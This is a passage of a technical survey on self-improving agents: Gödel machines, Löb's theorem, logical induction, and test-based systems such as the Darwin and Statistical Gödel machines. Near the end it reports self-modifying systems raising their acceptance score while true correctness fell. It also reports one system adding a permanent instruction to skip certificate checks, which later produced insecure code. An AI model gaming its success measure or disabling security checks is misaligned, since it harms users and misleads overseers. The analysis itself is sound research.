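The bounded theorem also has a constructive use. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses DupocBot, a version of FairBot that cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other program will cooperate. By Critch's theorem, two DupocBots cooperate if k is large enough, even though an endless chain of proofs about proofs can't fit into k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues checked this and related results in the proof assistant Lean, although a few outcomes still depend on an open question about proof length. Critch (2016) emphasises that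 such programs can cooperate without identical code, unlike earlier ones that tested for exact copies.

### Beliefs about one's own probabilities

An agent might instead assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz, 2013) investigates how accurate such beliefs can be. It considers a system that gives a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ of a language that has a symbol for P.

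The system can't know its own probabilities exactly. Suppose it were certain of their true values, and let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than ½". If P(G) is less than ½, the system is certain of G, so P(G) should be 1. If P(G) is ½ or more, the system is certain that G is false, so P(G) should be 0. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

The reflection principle of Christiano and colleagues avoids the contradiction by asking for slightly less than exact knowledge. For all rational numbers a and b:

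if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

Under this principle P(G) is exactly ½. The system is certain that P(G) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and equally certain for every narrower interval around ½. But it assigns probability ½ to the claim that P(G) is slightly below ½. Christiano and colleagues prove that some assignment of probabilities obeys both this principle and the ordinary laws of probability.

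In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. Suppose a system assigns a probability of ½ to φ, the statement "this coin will land heads". By the reflection principle, the system is certain that P(φ) lies between 0.4 and 0.6. It is therefore also certain that "if P(φ) is above 0.9, then φ" is true, because the condition is false. If Löb's theorem applied, the system would then have to accept φ, but it remains undecided. A consistent formal system can't avoid Löb's theorem in this way, because it can never prove that it has no proof of a particular statement.

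The principle has serious limits as a basis for approving a successor. No program can calculate such a P, and the existence proof gives no practical way to approximate it. The system also can't be certain that it obeys the principle. If it were certain, it could repeat the reasoning about G, conclude that P(G) is exactly ½ and therefore be certain that G is false.

More importantly, the principle covers only the system's present beliefs. A1 needs some reason to rely on what A0 will believe after it makes new observations and thinks more. Knowing its own current probabilities almost exactly doesn't give A1 that reason.

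### A market that trusts its later prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor, 2016) does address later beliefs. A logical inductor is a program that gives mathematical sentences a price between 0 and 1 each day and revises the prices as a separate process proves more theorems. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. The inductor must set its prices so that no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

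A logical inductor can therefore assign a probability of about 0.1 to "the trillionth decimal of π is a 7" before anyone has calculated the digit. Demski and colleagues explain that the usual test of rational beliefs assumes a bookmaker who knows all their logical consequences. Logical induction only requires that the beliefs not be easy to exploit.

The self-trust property compares the price Pₙ on day n with the price P_f(n) on a later day f(n). In simplified form:

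Pₙ(φ, given that P_f(n)(φ) > p) ≳ p

The symbol ≳ means that any shortfall disappears as n grows. If the inductor assumes that its later price for φ will exceed 0.99, it should already give φ a probability of at least about 0.99 under that assumption. Otherwise a trader could buy shares at the lower price, on condition that the later price exceeds 0.99, and sell them at a profit when it does.

The exact theorem softens the threshold, so a later price barely above p counts only in part. With a sharp threshold, self-reference would cause a problem again, because if φ stated "my price on day f(n) will not be above p", a later price above p would make φ false.

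Suppose A1 now assigns a probability of 0.6 to the claim that opening gate 3 is safe. A0 is the same inductor after a month of further computation, and it will open the gate only if it assigns the claim a probability above 0.99. Self-trust lets A1 conclude, without predicting A0's calculations, that if A0 opens the gate, opening it is safe with a probability of at least about 0.99. This is the closest probabilistic counterpart to the inference that A1 could not make with proofs.

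But the theorem applies only in the limit as n grows, and it does not specify a day by which the trust becomes reliable. A machine that runs for a finite time could act on seriously mistaken prices throughout.

Logical induction also takes a great deal of computation, as proof search does in a Gödel machine. The published algorithm finds each day's prices by a brute-force search through possible lists of prices. Faster algorithms may exist, but no logical inductor can run in polynomial time. If one could, a trader could calculate its prices too, and would then know whether the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below ½" was true. If it was true, the trader could buy a share for less than ½ that would pay 1. If it was false, the trader could sell a share for at least ½ that would pay nothing. Repeating this with similar sentences would bring unlimited profit.

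The guarantee also covers only the inductor's own later prices, so it supports letting the same program run for longer. Self-rewriting often means replacing the program with a different, faster one, and the self-trust theorem gives no reason to approve that change.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues look at choices instead of beliefs. Their agents compare the expected utility of changing themselves with that of staying as they are. These agents don't have to prove that every later action will meet some standard, so Löb's theorem doesn't block them the way it blocked A1.

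An agent's policy assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. A self-modifying action forces the policy to assign particular actions to other observations. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under this theory, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything.

In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the environment is fair, meaning that it responds to what the agent does and not to how the agent decides. A robot that rewires itself to turn left then does no better than one that simply turns left. Every policy with self-modifications has an equally good counterpart without them, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because one calculation settles everything in advance and leaves no later decision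 to trust.

In the other version, the agent decides what to do at each observation separately, while uncertain about its choices elsewhere. It can then fail to coordinate its choices, which would give it a reason to modify itself. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice and doesn't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, red is worth $4 and green only $2, so it picks red and misses the $10.

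Demski and colleagues therefore need several assumptions to show that this agent never strictly prefers a self-modification:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's action at exactly one other observation and doesn't force further self-modifications.
- A self-modification is worth the same as behaving identically without it and taking the forced action anyway.
- The agent knows that it will follow its decision rule, though not which actions the rule will select.
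- The agent is certain that its best action at one observation remains the best when it also takes the best ordinary action at the other.
- The agent expects the result of a joint optimisation to be worth at least the true maximum, even before it knows which action the optimisation will select.

Demski and colleagues see the last assumption as a weakness. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, which almost violates the Vingean principle. The proof also uses expectations about expectations, so the agent must assign consistent probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The reflection principle of Christiano and colleagues would allow this, but only in a form that an agent could not compute.

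The theorem gives an agent a reason to leave itself unchanged, but no reason to install a particular successor. In this model the agent calculates its best action instantly, so a faster method would bring no benefit. Many of a Gödel machine's most useful rewrites improve this calculation.

Demski and colleagues hope to use something like logical induction to model agents with limited computation. But an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has done little computation by then. They conjecture that extra conditions on the beliefs would solve this problem, but they have not yet proved this.

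*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption about joint optimisation. If the agent's expectation falls short of the true maximum by at most ε, a self-modification can look at most ε better than the best ordinary action, because the error doesn't grow in the rest of the proof. If the agent faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns from its rewards, the average error tends to 0, given further conditions on how accurately it learns.

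In one version of this result, the agent tries every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, but in an ever smaller share of its decisions. The proof then needs no special assumption about how the values of the combinations are related. The agent never has to try an irreversible self-modification, because under the fairness assumption such a modification is equivalent to a combination of ordinary actions.

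An agent that decides only once can't use this version. For agents that decide repeatedly, an average error that tends to 0 still allows rare errors, and a single one could be fatal. The proof also assumes that the agent and its modified successor share one system of beliefs. The paper leaves open what happens if the successor forms its beliefs with its own inductor.

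## Attempts to build a Gödel machine, and systems that replace proof with tests

The most serious attempt to build a Gödel machine began in Schmidhuber's group. Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber built a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer, on which a Gödel machine could run, and published their work in 2011 and 2012.

### A language for programs that inspect themselves

*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013) is an interview with Steunebrink about Sleight, the programming system he developed for this purpose. Sleight translates programs from Scheme, a small dialect of Lisp, into code for the virtual machine. Running code can read and change the virtual machine's internal registers, including all variables and the list of unfinished function calls. Since Sleight also stores code in variables, a program can rewrite its own source while it runs. A faulty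 program may break itself, but it can't crash the virtual machine.

A Gödel machine also has to choose when to examine itself. Sleight divides all work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two, which gave about 50 million chances to interrupt per second on an ordinary desktop computer. By default, Sleight pauses a process while another process reads it, which avoids state2theorem's problem of bits changing while they are being read. A programmer can also let the process continue and watch it change.

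Some earlier languages of this kind used a tower of interpreters, each running the one below it. A program could change the rules it ran under by altering the interpreter above, and in theory the tower had no top. Steunebrink objected that the rules of such a machine would have no foundation. A Gödel machine's hardware axioms need such a foundation because they describe fixed rules. Sleight has only one interpreter and imitates the tower with a stack of saved interpreter states.

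In October 2013 the Gödel machine was still unfinished. Steunebrink was encoding the rules of Sleight inside a program that ran on Sleight, and he mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. He didn't know how well existing theorem provers would work for proofs about running code that had limited resources and contained the prover. He was "not too optimistic" that one could start such a program and wait for results, so he was also working on a system that would grow under human supervision.

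No published report appears to describe a Gödel machine that has found and carried out a non-trivial proven rewrite. Zhang and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve, and that practical systems have replaced proof with statistical checks. Sleight gave programs access to their own code, but finding a first useful proof remained as hard as before.

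### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and four co-authors introduced in 2025, uses a benchmark instead of a proof. It modifies a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools. The machine keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, guided by the agents' scores.
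2. The parent writes a modified version of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks.
4. The machine can then add the new agent to the archive, with its score.

According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026), the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from software projects. The self-modification changes the scaffold but not the weights of the language model, which was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People supply the benchmark and the criteria for success.

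A modification produces a new agent and leaves the parent in the archive, so a bad modification wastes little more than the time taken to test it. Steunebrink distinguished this kind of change from one that a program makes to itself while running, which may be irreversible. A Gödel machine with a single lifetime has to modify itself while running.

Later systems have higher reported scores. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 78.3% on a set with the same name. But the systems used different language models, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from better self-modification.

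The Huxley-Gödel Machine gives each agent a random rating based on the results of the agent and its descendants, and the agent with the highest rating produces the next child. If an agent and its descendants have together solved 30 tasks and failed 18, its rating averages 31/50, or 0.62. This method is a rough empirical substitute for part of the target theorem, which also takes into account the value of the rewrites that follow.

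Darzi and colleagues compared ways of choosing edits while keeping the language model the same. Their method fits a simple formula to 96 trial edits and uses it to score new edits before running them. The table gives the average success rate over 12 runs on 145 tasks that the search had not used, taken from the programming benchmark Polyglot.

| Agent | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 22.0% | 57.4% |
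| Best of the 96 trial edits | 24.2% | 60.6% |
| Huxley-Gödel selection | 25.7% | 64.0% |
| Selection by the fitted formula | 28.4% | 65.2% |

Each run of either selection method used 9,280 task evaluations. The gains are much smaller than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30 points, though the scaffolds and benchmarks also differed. Trying many edits and keeping the best, without repeated self-improvement, produced about half of the improvement from Huxley-Gödel selection.

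### The Statistical Gödel Machine

A higher benchmark score can be due to luck, especially when a program tries hundreds of changes. The Statistical Gödel Machine, which Wu and colleagues first posted in October 2025, uses a statistical certificate to limit this risk.

One form of the certificate works like a bet. The program runs the old and new versions on randomly chosen tasks. It records X = 1 if only the new version succeeds, X = −1 if only the old one does, and X = 0 otherwise. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies the stake by 1 + λX after each task, where λ is the fraction of the stake it bets. With λ = 0.2, a win multiplies the stake by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8.

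If the new version is no better on average, the expected stake can't grow. A theorem by Jean Ville then shows that the chance of the stake ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The program accepts the new version once the stake reaches 1/α, and it can check the stake any number of times.

Here α is the test's share of the total error that the user accepts, and it shrinks from one test to the next. With a total of 5%, the stake must reach 40 in the first test, which takes 21 wins without a loss, and 2,200 in the tenth, which takes 43. Failed and interrupted tests use up their share too.

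The proof adds up the error probabilities of the separate tests, which don't have to be independent. It assumes that the program commits to the new version and the test rules before seeing the results, that the tasks are a valid sample, and that the program installs exactly the version it tested. If the measure of success also stays the same, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is an improvement. The program must not be able to rewrite the test, the test data or the record of how much of the allowed error it has used. The design therefore resembles the earlier proposals with a fixed verifier more than a machine that may rewrite everything.

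In the numerical integration experiment, the certificate reduced the share of runs with a bad change from 76.5% to zero, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%. But the certificate needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. A simpler rule that allowed each test its own 5% error did equally well with fewer comparisons. At the stricter accuracy level, the runs without a certificate made no errors either, so the certificate only added comparisons.

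Wu and colleagues also simulated changes with known effects. The share of runs that accepted any useless or harmful change was at most 0.20% with the certificate and between 3.35% and 3.95% with the simpler rule. Almost all of the difference came from changes that had no effect. The certificate also rejected more real improvements. When the largest available improvement was 0.10, it accepted an average of 0.32 improvements per run, while the simpler rule accepted 1.30.

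This is partly because later tests are stricter. With at most 512 comparisons, an improvement of 0.10 had a 28.7% chance of passing a test with a 5% error limit, but only a 4.6% chance of passing the test at the tenth attempt. No valid test could have raised the chance at that attempt above 14.6%. Wu and colleagues prove that a program with a fixed number of such comparisons per attempt will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever. Allowing more comparisons in later tests can avoid this limit.

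They also tested the method on a neural network that classifies images. In each of two rounds, a program trained the network further at three learning rates, which control how much the network changes at each step. It then compared the best resulting version with the current one on 25,000 random draws from a fixed set of images. In the first round, the new version alone was right on 3,941 draws and the old version alone on 954, so the program installed the new version. Accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. In the second round, the counts were 401 and 405, and the program kept the version it had.

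This is a single run with one accepted change, and lowering the learning rate during training is standard practice. The paper's 2026 revision also withdraws earlier claims of success on another image task and on a simulated lunar lander, because the statistical bounds in the paper's own graphs don't support them. Wu and colleagues discuss two later frameworks, SEA and Safe Harness, which study similar certificates in more detail, but don't claim that their method performs better than either.

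### What no automatic check can guarantee

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers a gate, a program that compares the current agent with a proposed successor and always answers "accept" or "reject". Its first theorem states that no gate can be both sound (accepting only improvements) and complete (accepting every improvement).

In the proof, a program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 with output 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current agent scores 0. The proposed successor contains a copy of the gate and uses the self-printing method to obtain its own code. It runs the gate on that code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. The gate therefore either accepts a program that is no improvement or rejects one that is.

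The theorem assumes that a successor can be any program, including one that runs the gate, with no limit on running time. It applies to any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as programs don't all score the same.

A second theorem covers a gate with an easier task, which is to return one improvement from a list of proposals if the list contains any. The gate may read the code that generates the list. No such gate can always succeed, because the list can contain one promising program that runs the gate and does the opposite of what it predicts. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help. If a random gate were right at least two-thirds of the time on every input, another program could simulate all its possible coin tosses and take the majority answer. That program would be an ordinary gate that is always right, which is impossible. Hiding the gate's code makes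 the bad program harder to write, but it still exists.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. It shows that every gate fails in some cases, but not that failures are common. A Gödel machine with a sound formal system is a sound but incomplete gate. For the score above, Moser and colleagues show that any such proof-based gate misses infinitely many improvements. To prove an improvement, the gate must prove that the current agent will never output 1, and no formal system proves all true statements of this kind.

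Their third theorem restores both guarantees by adding limits. The gate tests at most B proposals, spends a limited time generating each, and runs each for at most T steps. It can therefore test every proposal and will find an improvement if one exists, as measured within T steps. The earlier trick no longer works because testing all the proposals takes the gate more than T steps, so a program that runs the gate can't finish in time.

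But the agent can still get worse. Suppose it solves ten tasks correctly but exceeds the time limit on each, so its true score is 10 and its measured score is 0. An update makes one task fast and breaks another, which raises the measured score to 1 and lowers the true score to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5. The gate accepts every update because the measured score rises each time. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically retesting with a longer time limit. This result seems more relevant to real systems than the first two, because it doesn't require a program designed to defeat the gate.

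### What self-rewriting can add

In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) asks whether an agent can solve problems that were previously impossible for it by rewriting itself. Lu proves that if a self-rewriting agent always halts with the correct yes-or-no answer, then an ordinary program can solve the same problem, given access to every outside source of answers available to the agent, such as a database or a teacher. The program simulates the agent step by step, including every change the agent makes to its own method of improvement.

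The theorem assumes that answers are exact, that rewrites are deterministic and computable by a program with access to A, and that A includes everything the agent consults. A new source of answers may enlarge the set of problems the agent can solve. A finite amount of training data can't do this by itself, since a programmer could have written the same data into the original program. The theorem implies that no series of rewrites lets an agent with only computable resources decide, for every program, whether it halts.

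Lu's theorem doesn't limit practical improvement. For example, an agent can keep storing answers it has worked out, and so answer more and more questions quickly. Schmidhuber's claims for the Gödel machine concern reward and speed, so the theorem doesn't contradict them.

Even within these limits, self-revision isn't always the best method. In one of Lu's experiments, an agent revised its rule for choosing questions to ask a teacher. After the kinds of questions changed, the revised rule did much better than the old one. But a simple rule that always chose the most informative question did slightly better than the revised rule and examined about 1/65 as many samples.

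### Proof and test compared

A valid target theorem compares the machine's whole future with and without a rewrite, but it is only as reliable as the axioms. A benchmark score measures an agent's performance on particular tasks. The certificate of Wu and colleagues goes further by limiting the chance that the new version is no better on average. But an agent can improve on average and still have a new failure that is rare and disastrous. A rewrite proved to raise expected utility can also introduce such a failure, unless the utility function gives the disaster enough weight.

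A proof can cover situations that have never occurred. Tests usually provide little information about situations unlike those tested, but they can cover everything if a proof shows that they are sufficient. In Lu's example, a rule adds some of the last three binary digits of a number and outputs 1 if the sum is odd. Suppose the rule adds the last two digits. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6 it outputs 0, 1 and 1, but so does a rule that uses only the third digit from the end. The numbers 1, 2 and 4 test each digit separately, so the correct answers for these three determine the rule for every number, provided it is known in advance that the rule has this form. Lu proves that no general method can find a sufficient set of tests for arbitrary programs, even when there are only two candidates.

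Under BIOPS with 16 instructions, each extra instruction in a proof technique multiplies the search time by 16. The number of comparisons needed in a statistical test depends instead on the size of the improvement. According to a formula from Wu and colleagues, about 2,400 comparisons are enough to give an improvement of 10 percentage points a 90% chance of passing the first test. A one-point improvement needs about 236,000 for the same chance, rising to only about 368,000 at the tenth test.

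How long those comparisons take depends on the task. In the image experiment, each set of 25,000 took about half a minute, while training took about four hours. For a coding agent, each comparison means attempting a software task twice. With only 60 comparisons, a change would pass the same test only if the observed gain were at least about 35 points, which is more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's entire reported improvement. Other tests can need fewer comparisons, but small gains on small benchmarks are still weak evidence.

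Neither proof nor testing corrects a bad measure of success. A Gödel machine can prove that it should exploit a badly written reward axiom, and a statistical certificate can confirm a real improvement in the wrong score. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where the score used to accept changes rose while correctness, as judged by an outside measure, fell.

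They also describe an experiment with Hyperagents, a system that can modify both a task agent and its own method of improvement. Some benchmark tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates, which no independent authority had verified. The system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a benchmark without the faulty tasks. An archive of earlier versions would let someone undo such a change, but only after noticing that the wrong behaviour had raised the score.
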